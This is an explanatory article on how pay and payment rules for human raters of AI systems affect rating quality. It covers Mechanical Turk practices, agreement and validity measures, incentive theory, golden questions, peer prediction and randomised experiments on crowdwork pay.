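# Crowdworker pay and the quality of human ratings of AI systems

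## How people are paid to rate AI systems

In human evaluation, people called raters judge what an AI system produces. Researchers rely on it where no answer key exists. A program can check an arithmetic answer more easily than it can check whether a summary is clear or a legal memo would satisfy a client. Raters may be online workers paid a few cents a judgement, lawyers earning more than $100 an hour, graduate students, or members of the public who vote without pay. Critics say poor pay makes the ratings worse, and some want other AI systems to take over the work.

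### From outputs to a ranking

The person or organisation that posts a rating task and pays for it is called the requester. The requester runs two or more AI systems on the same prompts, removes the systems' names, shuffles the order of the outputs, writes instructions and sends everything to the raters. Each rater either scores one output at a time, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two outputs shown side by side, which is called a pairwise comparison.

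*ActReview* (2026), which trains language models to write useful peer reviews of scientific papers, is a small-scale example of the routine. The researchers took 200 test items and gave each comparison to two raters with graduate-level training and peer review experience. Both raters saw the same paper and two anonymous outputs in random order, then chose a winner or a tie on several criteria, such as technical accuracy and overall quality. A win for the project's own model scored 1. To get a win rate, the researchers averaged the two raters' scores, averaged the results over all comparisons and multiplied by 100. The raters made the same choice 93% of the time, and when they differed, the researchers kept both opinions.

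To rank many systems from pairwise choices, requesters often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength, s, and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Requesters find the strengths that best fit the choices, then rank the systems from strongest to weakest.

The rating format can matter a great deal even when the raters and their pay stay the same. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. They then asked 51 legal professionals to judge the documents with a rubric (a checklist that awards points) and by pairwise comparison. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the intended order and 0 is no relation, pairwise comparison scored 0.908 and the rubric 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric.

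### Who rates, and for what

Crowd workers take on small tasks as contractors through an open online platform. They usually receive flat pay, a fixed sum for each completed task regardless of the quality of the work.

Contracted specialists charge for their professional knowledge, most often by the hour. In the legal study, 40 of the 51 raters came through Snorkel AI, a data company, which typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The other 11 worked at law firms and took part pro bono, with no extra pay. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on real work tasks from 44 occupations, used raters from the relevant occupation, who spent over an hour on each comparison on average. The paper describes the experts recruited to write the tasks as well compensated but gives no rate. Some specialists are paid by the piece. *ScholarEval* (2025), a system for assessing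 research ideas, paid experts $25 for each idea they evaluated and another $10 if they completed written feedback.

Salaried staff and students are not paid for individual judgements. They rate as part of a job or a course, or as a favour to a colleague. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used professors, postdoctoral researchers and students, most of them from their own institutions, to build a set of reference answers. They put the cost in staff time at about €6,300. The remaining raters, public voters, receive no money. On a site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one, and in return gets free use of the models.

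Researchers have come to rely less on crowd workers and more on other raters, such as students and hired experts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers in natural language processing, the field that builds language software. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks published from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% of those from 2022 to 2025. The share done by other named groups, including students and hired experts, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share done by the researchers themselves rose from 6.7% to 10.5%. The sample favours papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract, and only about half of the tasks involve judging a model's output, so these figures are a rough guide to AI evaluation. Even in the later period, the papers gave no information on whether anyone was paid for 36.7% of the tasks.

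### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Most of the evidence on pay and rating quality comes from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran for 21 years until closing it in September 2026. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did the work that computers could not (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026).

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, the unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, a single self-contained question. According to the platform's documentation, a requester who wanted labels for 10,000 images posted 10,000 HITs, set the reward for each and chose how many different workers should answer it. The minimum reward was one cent per task, however long the task took. Requesters could also restrict eligibility by country or past record. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation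 Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 100 finished tasks and a 97% approval rate, requirements they described as lower than usual.

A worker accepted a task, finished it before a timer ran out and submitted the answer. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject it, and the worker was paid only if it was approved. If the requester did nothing, the platform approved the work automatically. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) applied the same rule to the last tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for a rejection, but it also made workers independent contractors and stated that Amazon was not responsible for resolving their disputes with requesters. The requester owned the work as soon as the worker had performed it, before deciding whether to pay. A worker who thought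 a rejection unfair could write to the requester, but Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* warned that some requesters did not read their messages every day. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which could shut the worker out of later tasks.

Requesters could add a bonus to the stated reward, usually for particularly good work, but they didn't have to. Workers therefore ordinarily received flat pay under the threat of a penalty. Pay became performance-based, with a bonus that depended on the measured quality of the work, only when the requester announced such a rule and kept to it.

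This system works badly for opinions. A requester can check a phone number typed from a photograph by looking at the photograph, but when a worker says that the second of two chatbot answers is better, the requester cannot tell a random click from an honest minority view. To catch raters who are not reading, requesters can hide golden questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary ones. Such checks are far from universal. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found reports of any filtering after collection for only 23.9% of tasks from 2022 to 2025.

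Another remedy is to have more people rate each item, which also increased the fees on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to its *Pricing* page, Amazon added 20% to every reward and bonus, and a further 20% to the reward when ten or more workers answered the same item. At ten cents a judgement, 1,000 comparisons cost $360 including fees with three raters per comparison, and $1,400 with ten.

### Three meanings of quality

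People who argue about rating quality often mean different things by it. Accuracy is how well a rating matches a reference label, the judgement that the researchers treat as correct. The label may come from an expert or, as in the legal study, from how the researchers made the material.

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same judgement. Two raters who chose between two options by tossing coins would agree half the time on average, so researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 75% of choices and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and can be used with more than two raters and with other kinds of scale.

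A rating is valid if it measures what the evaluation is about. For example, a "helpfulness" score is valid if it rises with the help people actually get.

Yang and colleagues point out that high agreement between raters does not prove that their ratings are valid, because raters can converge on surface features only loosely related to quality. They tested this on their own lawyers, using a statistical model given only features such as word counts, reading ease and the number of headings. It predicted which document a lawyer would prefer with a score of 0.67, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The lawyers may have been misled by appearances, or the better memos may also have been longer or better organised. Agreement alone could not rule out the first explanation.

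Raters who often disagree can still produce a sound ranking when their judgements are pooled. In the same study, two lawyers who compared different samples from the same pair of quality levels favoured the same level only 55% of the time, and a single judgement favoured the document intended to be better 67% of the time. Pooling these judgements produced the 0.908 match with the intended order.

Accurate ratings are not necessarily valid, because the reference label may not measure the quality that raters are supposed to judge. Suppose someone tests raters of legal briefs by asking which brief won its case. A rater could score well by noticing which side had the stronger facts, while a good judge of drafting could score badly.

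Some disagreement between raters is not error. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a study by Kryscinski and colleagues in which people marked the most important sentences in a document. The majority agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per document. Raters can also disagree because researchers have not defined what they want rated. Howcroft and colleagues, whose review the survey also covers, examined 478 questions that researchers had put to raters and found no definition of the quality being rated for more than half. Researchers used "fluency" for 15 different criteria. Better pay might make raters read more closely, but without a definition they still would not know which criterion the researcher meant.

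### Random and systematic error

How much harm bad ratings do depends on whether the errors consistently favor one model. If careful raters prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, but 30% of raters click at random and so choose A half the time, the observed rate is 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 50% = 53.5%. Model A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.5.

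The number of votes needed to distinguish a lead from luck is proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so the requester needs about twice as many votes (1/0.7²). The usual 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the lead at about 385 votes with careful raters and about 785 with the mixed group. A share of 30% is plausible, at least for surveys. Huang and colleagues threw out 59 of their 207 responses for spam or incompleteness.

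This random error favours neither model, and enough votes will put the two in the right order, although the measured lead stays too small. On this arithmetic, careless raters mainly add expense, and they are better value than careful ones if they cost less than half as much per vote. But many studies don't collect enough votes. The median human evaluation of generated text covers 100 items, according to a review by van der Lee and colleagues that Gehrmann and colleagues cite. With one vote per item, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Comparing good systems that differ only slightly takes far more votes. For machine translation, Wei and Jia estimate that detecting a one-point difference on a 100-point scale requires 10,000 perfect judgements.

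The result changes if the same 30% of raters always pick the longer answer instead of clicking at random, and model B writes the longer answers. Model A's observed rate falls to 0.7 × 55%, or 38.5%, so the worse model appears to win easily. Because this error is systematic, more votes only make the requester more certain of the wrong result. A cautious requester might still have doubts after 100 votes, but after 10,000 the margin of error is only about one percentage point. A preference for length is a realistic worry, since Sun and colleagues found that ratings of several qualities of a summary, including how informative it was, correlated with its length. Higher pay would help if raters used length as a shortcut to save time, but not if they sincerely liked long answers.

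### The argument against crowd ratings

Critics of crowd rating argue that platforms pay raters badly, and that low pay, or pay that doesn't depend on quality, makes raters careless. They also argue that careless ratings mislead people about how good AI systems are, and that automated raters, usually other large language models, would do the job as well or better. Any one of these claims can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

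Testing the claim about low pay requires records of workers' hourly earnings, which published evaluations seldom provide. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, only 31.8% of the tasks from 2022 to 2025 came with a specific pay figure. Low pay may also be unjust regardless of its effect on the data.

Whether low pay causes carelessness is harder to establish. A lawyer paid $125 an hour differs from a crowd worker in training and in the time allowed for each judgement, as well as in pay, so comparing their ratings does not isolate the effect of pay. Requesters who pay badly may also run bad studies. Huynh and colleagues, whose work Gehrmann and colleagues discuss, found that workers rated 35% of requesters as paying poorly or very badly, while 28% of the studies had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions and about 25% had technical faults. Workers confused by poor instructions can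 give the same answers as careless ones. The cleanest test is to give similar people the same task, assign their pay at random and compare the results.

If low pay makes raters careless, how much this distorts conclusions about AI depends on the kind of error and the number of votes. A few random clicks have little effect in a large sample, but a ranking can be reversed if many raters prefer long answers.

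To justify replacing human raters with language models, researchers need to compare the two directly, on validity as well as agreement, because a model that doesn't get tired can still rate longer answers higher. They also need a standard that critics of crowd ratings accept. Critics who consider crowd ratings worthless cannot use a model's agreement with those ratings as a reason to recommend it.

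## What economic theory predicts about pay and careful rating

The claim that poor pay makes raters careless is about incentives, which economists usually study with the principal–agent model. A principal (here the requester) pays an agent (the rater) for work whose quality depends on effort the principal cannot see. The rater chooses the level of effort that gives the largest expected payment minus the cost of that effort. The requester anticipates this when choosing a payment rule, which must make the job worth accepting and leave the rater better off working carefully than carelessly.

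In the simplest version of the model, raising flat pay does not improve quality. Whether a worker is guaranteed one dollar or ten, careful and careless work earn the same amount, and careless work takes less time. Flat pay needs to be high enough to attract workers, but after that the requester can only improve the work by tying pay to quality.

### Fear of rejection

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, changed one assumption. Flat pay on Mechanical Turk was never quite certain, because the requester could reject the work. In their model, the worker picks the quality level q that maximises

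p·Pr(base|q) + b·Pr(bonus|q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment and b is the bonus. Pr(base|q) and Pr(bonus|q) are the worker's estimates of the probability of receiving each payment for work of quality q. These estimates may be wrong. For example, a worker who doesn't know that a requester approves everything will still worry about rejection. The last term, c(q), is the burden on the worker of producing quality q, mostly time and effort. It can be negative for someone who enjoys the work.

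Suppose a worker values the time needed for careless work at 20 cents and for careful work at 60 cents. The worker expects the requester to accept careful work always and careless work 90% of the time. With a flat payment of p, the worker expects to gain p − $0.60 from careful work and 0.9p − $0.20 from careless work. Careful work is the better choice only if 0.1p is more than 40 cents, so the payment has to exceed $4.00. At 50 cents, the worker would take the job, do it carelessly and gain 25 cents on average.

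Suppose the requester keeps the base at 50 cents and adds a bonus, b, that careful workers win 90% of the time and careless workers 20% of the time. Careful work is then worth $0.50 + 0.9b − $0.60 to the worker, and careless work is worth $0.45 + 0.2b − $0.20. Careful work is worth more if 0.7b is more than 35 cents, which requires a bonus above 50 cents. With a bonus just above that, the requester pays about 95 cents on average for careful work, instead of more than $4.00.

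The bonus costs less because it depends on a check that better distinguishes careful from careless work. Careful work raises the chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, but it raises the chance of the bonus by 70. If the worker expected the requester to reject half of all careless work, flat pay of just over 80 cents would be enough. If careless workers won the bonus 70% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed $1.75.

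The formula leaves out the damage a rejection does to a worker's approval rate. If a rejection also cost the worker $3 in lost future work, flat pay in the example would only have to exceed $1.00. Workers with a good approval rate to protect may therefore rate carefully for pay that would otherwise be too low.

In this model, higher flat pay never makes the work worse and may improve it, because the worker has more to lose from a rejection. A promise to accept all work protects workers from unfair rejections, but it also removes a reason to be careful.

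For a bonus to work, the task must be effort-responsive, meaning that a reasonable amount of extra effort produces better work. A rater who knows no contract law will not judge a contract much better for an extra dollar. Care must also take enough effort that people would otherwise skimp on it, and the bonus must be large enough to make up for that effort. Finally, trying harder must noticeably raise a rater's chance of getting the bonus. If nearly everyone gets it, or almost no one does, raters have little reason to try.

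### Why opinions are hard to reward

People may legitimately prefer different chatbot answers, so a requester often has no correct label to check a rating against. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the requester cannot judge a rater by the quality of the AI system trained on the ratings, because developers pool each rater's choices with those of many other people and with AI-generated data.

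In one model, a rater considers each comparison carefully with probability η (eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful rater prefers answer A with the same probability as a person drawn at random from the population. If the population is evenly split on a comparison, careful raters and coin-tossers choose A equally often, so their choices on it can't be told apart.

Having an expert check the ratings doesn't solve this. If a careful rater and an expert each have a 70% chance of preferring A, they will agree 58% of the time, while a rater who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. An expert can learn much more from clear cases. If the careful rater and the expert each have a 95% chance of preferring A, they will agree about 90% of the time.

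On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, experts would need to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's judgements to assess that rater reasonably well, even with the best possible test. If a rater makes 1,000 judgements a week, weekly checks would cover 10% to 50% of them, which is impractical. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

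### Golden questions and repeated items

When a requester has no answer key for a job, they can still check raters' work by including golden questions, whose correct answers they already know. Suppose a job includes ten golden questions with two options each, and the requester pays a bonus for at least eight correct answers. A rater who guesses at random has a 5% chance of earning the bonus, while one who gets each question right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. With that check, the bonus in the earlier example would need to be only about 40 cents.

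Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good golden questions must have answers that are certain and look like the other items. If thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer isn't evidence of low effort, and the requester would be docking pay for an honest opinion. If a question stands out, raters can answer it carefully and rush the rest. These requirements conflict because many ordinary comparisons are close, so a very easy one may stand out.

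To solve this, the researchers take the questions from the ordinary items. They use a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which answer people will prefer, and select the comparisons it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time for the 10% of items it was most certain about. They suggest that people then review the selection.

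They also tested 90 raters on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Some raters saw golden questions chosen in this way, while others saw items containing an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The natural-looking golden questions produced a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining items between raters who passed every check and those who failed at least one. This suggests that natural-looking questions are better at identifying careful raters, but it does not show that they make raters more careful, which is what a payment rule is meant to do.

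Because the answers to golden questions must be certain, the questions mostly test whether raters are paying attention, and a rater can pass them all while judging subtle cases badly. If the reward model used to pick the questions is biased towards long answers, the requester may also end up paying raters to favour long answers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters without an answer key by showing them some comparisons twice. A rater who chooses at random will repeat the same choice half the time. If a fully careful rater repeats it 99% of the time, a rater who is careful on only 80% of items and guesses on the rest will repeat it 89% of the time. The check works even when the population is evenly split on a comparison, because it compares each rater's choices only with their own.

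Repeating an item can also reveal far more about a rater's effort than checking the rating against an expert's. The paper uses Fisher information to measure how much each check reveals. For a rater who is careful on 90% of items, one repeated item provides about as much information as 165 expert checks of comparisons on which careful people and experts both split 70–30.

That advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeated item by being consistent. Golden questions can detect this kind of systematic error, but only if the requester includes cases in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

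### How many checks a contract needs

Both 2025 papers also examine how the number of checked items affects the payment rule. They compare the requester's payoff with the ideal payoff if the requester could observe effort directly. They assume that raters dislike risk, so raters prefer a certain $10 to a gamble that pays $10 on average. When a check covers only a few items, a careful rater may fail through bad luck, so the requester has to offer extra pay to make up for that risk.

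With a pass-or-fail bonus, the requester's shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items. Checking 100 items instead of 10 reduces the shortfall to a little under a quarter of its size.

That is slow compared with an ordinary statistical test. If a rater's effort were fixed well above the pass mark, the chance of failing by accident would fall exponentially as the requester checked more items. But when many checks make passing almost certain, a rater can ease off a little and still be very likely to pass. As n grows, the rater's best choice of effort moves closer to the pass mark, so the risk of failure falls much more slowly.

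Paying raters in proportion to the share of checks they pass does better. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 10 items to 100 cuts it to a tenth. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule can achieve a faster rate. Proportional pay has no pass mark, so raters can't settle for just clearing one, and a little more care always earns a little more money.

These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how many items a requester should check. The size of the shortfall depends on how much raters dislike risk and effort and how much the requester values better data, and the papers assume all three. If raters cared only about their average pay, checking a single item would be enough in theory, provided the stakes were high enough. For practical use, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions.

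### Paying for informative agreement

Requesters can also check raters against each other, but paying a bonus for matching another rater can give raters a reason to lie. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example about product reviews that also applies to chatbot answers. Half of the answers are good and half are bad. A rater has an 85% chance of finding a good answer helpful and a 45% chance of finding a bad one helpful. A rater who finds an answer unhelpful has reason to think it is bad, but the next rater still has a 54% chance of finding it helpful, so the first rater is more likely to earn the bonus by calling it helpful.

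Their alternative, peer prediction, uses each rater's report to forecast another rater's report, and pays the first rater according to how good the forecast was. Under one such rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. If the rater in the example honestly reports "unhelpful", the forecast is 54% helpful and 46% unhelpful, and the expected score is −0.69. If the rater falsely reports "helpful", the forecast is 71% helpful and 29% unhelpful. This forecast is overconfident, so the expected score falls to −0.75.

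Honest rating therefore pays, even for a rater who expects to be in the minority. The requester can add a constant to the scores so that nobody loses money, and scale them up enough to make reading the answers properly worth the effort.

The method requires the requester to know in advance how often people find good and bad answers helpful. Honesty is a rater's best choice only if they expect the others to be honest. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that few raters will check the mathematics themselves. A rater with extra knowledge of the others' tastes may also be tempted to report what the others are likely to say.

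Later versions compare raters' answers over many items to estimate how they are related. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) points out that if two people have opposite tastes, a rule should pay them for disagreeing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes paying raters for mutual information, which measures how much one person's reports help to predict another's. Two raters who always click on the first answer agree every time, but their reports contain no information about each other, so they earn nothing. Distorting an honest opinion cannot increase the mutual information and may reduce it.

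Raters can still earn more under this rule by following an easy cue than by rating honestly. Suppose two honest raters agree on 75% of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. Each rater's choices then carry about 0.19 bits of information about the other's. If both instead pick the longer answer, which appears on the left in half of the comparisons, they always agree. The figure then rises to 1 bit, so they would earn about five times as much for almost no work.

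The mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it covers raters misreporting opinions they have formed, and length is separate information that both raters can see. The raters don't have to conspire, since each only has to suspect that the others are skimming.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists this kind of problem among the main reasons few people use peer prediction in practice. Honesty is only one of many stable patterns of behaviour, and some of the others pay as much or more. The paper also cites laboratory research in which people did not always tell the truth under such rules.

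*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives an example in which seven of ten people prefer painting A and three prefer painting B. If the group had predicted on average that only 20% would choose B, the people who chose it would score well despite being in the minority, because 30% actually did.

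The method relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it than other people do. They should therefore expect their true opinion to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The method adds a question to every item, which raises the requester's cost per rating.

### Who takes the job and how they see the pay

Pay can change the quality of ratings without changing anyone's effort, because it affects who accepts the job. A higher flat rate may attract skilled people who have better-paid alternatives, but it also attracts people who plan to rush. In the worked example, a flat dollar leaves a careful worker 40 cents ahead and a careless one 70. With a 50-cent base and a one-dollar bonus, the careful worker is 80 cents ahead and the careless one 45. A bonus with a good check therefore makes the job relatively more attractive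 to people who intend to do it well.

Selection can also bias an experiment on pay. Ho and colleagues note that if a requester posts two versions of a task that differ only in base pay, most workers will choose the better-paid one. The two groups may then differ in skill as well as in effort, so researchers have to prevent workers from choosing between the versions.

Workers may also care whether the pay is fair. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen proposed that people work harder for a wage they consider fair, so an employer may profit from paying more than the market requires. If they are right, higher flat pay could improve ratings even when the requester guarantees acceptance.

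Paying people can also weaken the motives they already have, which psychologists call crowding out intrinsic motivation. The best-known evidence among economists comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). According to the 1998 working paper, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 Israeli shekels for attending and answered 50 questions from a test similar to an IQ test. One group got nothing more, while the other groups also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

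Students offered no extra payment answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those offered 0.1 shekels averaged 23.1, while those offered 1 or 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. A second experiment, in which pairs of high-school students collected money for charity, showed a similar pattern. Unpaid pairs raised 239 shekels on average, pairs who kept 1% raised 154, and pairs who kept 10% raised 219.

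The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than the evidence that larger payments work better than small ones. The drop in test scores from no extra payment to 0.1 shekels had a p-value of 0.09, so it could plausibly be due to chance, while the rise from 0.1 to 1 shekel had a p-value of 0.0004. Much of the drop came from students who seem to have given up. Eleven of the 40 students offered 0.1 shekels had fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six of the 40 offered nothing extra.

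In the model of Ho and colleagues, adding a bonus for better work never reduces quality, so the model cannot explain such a drop unless the payment also changes c(q), perhaps by making the task less enjoyable or a good result less satisfying. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe another interpretation, in which participants infer the purpose of the activity from the payment rule. They might take a tiny payment to mean that the work doesn't matter much.

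In *Effort for Payment*, Heyman and Ariely (2004) expect effort to rise with pay in money markets, but to be high whatever the payment in social markets. Crowd workers who take on tasks to earn money are already in a money market, so crowding out is a poor argument against raising their pay. It is a better argument against giving a few cents to people who now rate for free, such as visitors to a public voting site. It may also apply to token bonuses for paid workers, since the students in Haifa who did better than the 0.1-shekel group had been paid a flat fee for attending.

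### What experiments can test

These theories predict different effects on quality when a requester changes the pay of randomly assigned workers who have already accepted the job.

| Change | If base pay is certain | If workers fear rejection | If fairness or intrinsic motivation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher flat pay | No change | Same or better | Better, if the old rate seemed unfair |
| A promise to accept nearly all work | No change | Same or worse | No clear prediction |
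| A large bonus for measured quality | Better | Better | Better |
| A tiny bonus for measured quality | Little or no change | Little or no change | Possibly worse |

On tasks where extra effort doesn't help, neither of the first two theories predicts any benefit from a bonus. Researchers can look for such tasks beforehand by offering flat pay and checking whether people who spend longer do better work.

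These predictions are harder to test on opinions than on tasks with correct answers. If a requester pays raters to match each other, agreement should rise even if raters are guessing the majority view or choosing the longer answer. An experiment on such a bonus therefore has to measure quality by something other than agreement.

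## Randomised experiments on pay and quality

The best-known early experiment on crowd pay found that higher pay led workers to do more tasks but did not improve their accuracy. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered Mechanical Turk workers different flat payments per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Some workers put images in order, while others looked for words in a jumble of letters.

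Mason and Watts attributed their result to anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first number one sees. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe a survey that Mason and Watts gave their workers afterwards. Workers thought the task should have paid more than it did, and those who had received more named higher sums. A higher rate also raised their idea of a fair wage, so they had little reason to feel better treated.

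Yin and colleagues also point to a simpler reason. A worker who can go on to another task earns more by doing each one just well enough and moving on. If a careful rating takes 60 seconds and a careless one takes 20, then at 5 cents a rating, careful workers earn $3 an hour and careless ones earn $9. Doubling the rate raises these to $6 and $18, so the gain from rushing also doubles, from $6 to $12 an hour. This matters for AI evaluation because requesters often post comparisons in long batches.

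Mason and Watts found that how they paid workers made more difference than how much. They paid some workers a piece rate for each word found and others what they call a quota, only for each puzzle completed. The quota produced better work for less money.

Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that the flat pay rate made no difference to the quality of data from American workers on Mechanical Turk, but did affect the quality of data from workers in India.

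### A dollar for proofreading

Ho and colleagues got a different result for flat pay. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words that contained 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Every worker saw the same preview and the same base pay of 50 cents, and learned of any extra money only after accepting the job. This meant the pay scheme could not affect who took the job, so differences between the groups should reflect how people worked.

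The researchers told one group nothing about a bonus. They promised a second group an extra dollar regardless of how well they worked, and a third group the dollar for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Within each group, they also told half the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay. The first typo appeared near the top of the article, so almost any submission would meet this condition.

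Among workers without that guarantee, both kinds of bonus raised the number of typos found by 1.3 on average. The unconditional dollar brought the cost to $1.50 a worker. With the conditional bonus, the cost was about a third lower, at 97 cents a worker, because fewer than half of the workers earned it.

The guarantee that one typo was enough led workers to find 1.5 fewer typos when they had no bonus and 1.3 fewer when they had the unconditional dollar. It made no clear difference to workers on the conditional bonus, who already had a more demanding target.

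Higher flat pay improved quality and a promise of acceptance reduced it, as Ho and colleagues' model predicts for workers who fear rejection. However, they designed the model after seeing the results, so the match is not independent support for it. The statistical evidence for each comparison is also moderate. The p-values ranged from 0.015 to 0.042 after correction for six comparisons, and the tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for a difference only in the expected direction.

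A follow-up with new workers supports the main finding. The same conditional $1 bonus again raised the number of typos found, this time by 1.2. A bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found worked about as well as one for finding 75%, though the evidence that the 25% bonus helped was weaker (p = 0.082). A bonus for finding 100% was not clearly better than no bonus, perhaps because some workers thought the target was impossible and gave up.

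Offering workers the dollar for finding five typos backfired. They found 1.9 fewer typos than the 25% group and about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus, even though five typos is nearly the same requirement as 25% when an article contains 20. Workers in the 25% group did not know how many typos the article contained and may have aimed high to be safe, while those in the five-typo group knew exactly when they had done enough. This is a reason for requesters to keep golden questions hidden and to describe the standard in relative terms.

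Another part of the follow-up varied the size of the bonus among 451 workers. A 5-cent bonus for finding 75% of the typos did not improve performance. Bonuses of 50 cents and $1 did, though the second 50 cents added less than the first. Across all the amounts, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus.

### Surprise, gratitude and repeated tasks

Workers in the proofreading experiment learned about the money only after taking the job, so they might have worked harder out of gratitude. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra had found such an effect on oDesk, a platform for longer jobs. People who accepted work at $3 an hour and then heard that they would get $4 did better work than both the people hired at $3 with no raise and the people hired at $4.

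Ho and colleagues tested this with a different task, in which workers said whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. To stop people from choosing the best-paid version, the researchers first paid 5 cents to anyone willing to hear about future tasks. They then picked 800 of them, assigned each to one of four pay schemes and showed each person only that version.

Workers paid a flat $1.50 gave more correct answers than workers paid a flat 50 cents. Workers who accepted the job at 50 cents and then learned they would get another dollar did about as well as those on a flat $1.50, so the surprise itself added nothing. Workers who could earn the extra dollar by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than everyone else, including those guaranteed the same dollar.

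Flat pay helped in both of these tasks, but not in the experiments of Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that the earlier tasks were easy enough for people to do well even at low pay, or came with instructions that told workers what the requester would accept. Unlike Mason and Watts, Ho and colleagues let each person do a type of task only once. Workers who rushed had more time for other requesters' work, but could not repeat the task for the same generous pay. If this explains the different results, a requester who pays generously for a single long evaluation may get more careful work, while one who raises the rate on an open batch of 10,000 comparisons may mostly get faster completion.

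### Small bonuses and large ones

Two other experiments seemed to show that bonuses do not improve quality. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial or social incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk and found that most made little difference to quality. Four of the schemes tied money to performance, but the bonus was only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. The small size of the bonus is a plausible explanation, since a 5-cent bonus on a 50-cent base also did not improve proofreading.

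Yin and colleagues paid 1 cent per task plus a much larger bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good performance. In one task, workers clicked on a moving target for three minutes and earned the bonus if they clicked correctly more than 400 times. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each job contained two tasks of the same kind, and 100 workers did each kind of task under each pay scheme.

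When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect. Workers offered 32 cents did not click more, find more differences or spend longer looking than workers offered 4 cents. Yin and colleagues offered every group a bonus, so their experiment could not show whether offering one helps. Ho and colleagues argue that even 4 cents may have been enough to get nearly all the effort workers could give.

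That argument is hard to reconcile with their own model. In the model, the base payment gives workers a reason to be careful, because the requester may reject careless work, and a larger base does not make a bonus worth less. If a 5-cent bonus was too small to make anyone proofread more carefully, it is unclear why 4 cents was enough for a task of a few minutes. Perhaps people who accept jobs with a base of 2 cents value their time less. Or perhaps workers judge a bonus relative to the base, so 4 cents seems generous with a base of 1 cent, while 5 cents seems small with a base of 50.

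The second half of Yin and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that people judge pay by comparison. When the bonus rose from 4 cents on the first task to 32 on the second, workers gained 49 more clicks between tasks than workers who stayed at 4 cents. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, the change in workers' clicks between tasks was 64 lower than for workers who stayed at 32. In the picture task, the same cut led workers to find about 0.75 fewer of the five differences.

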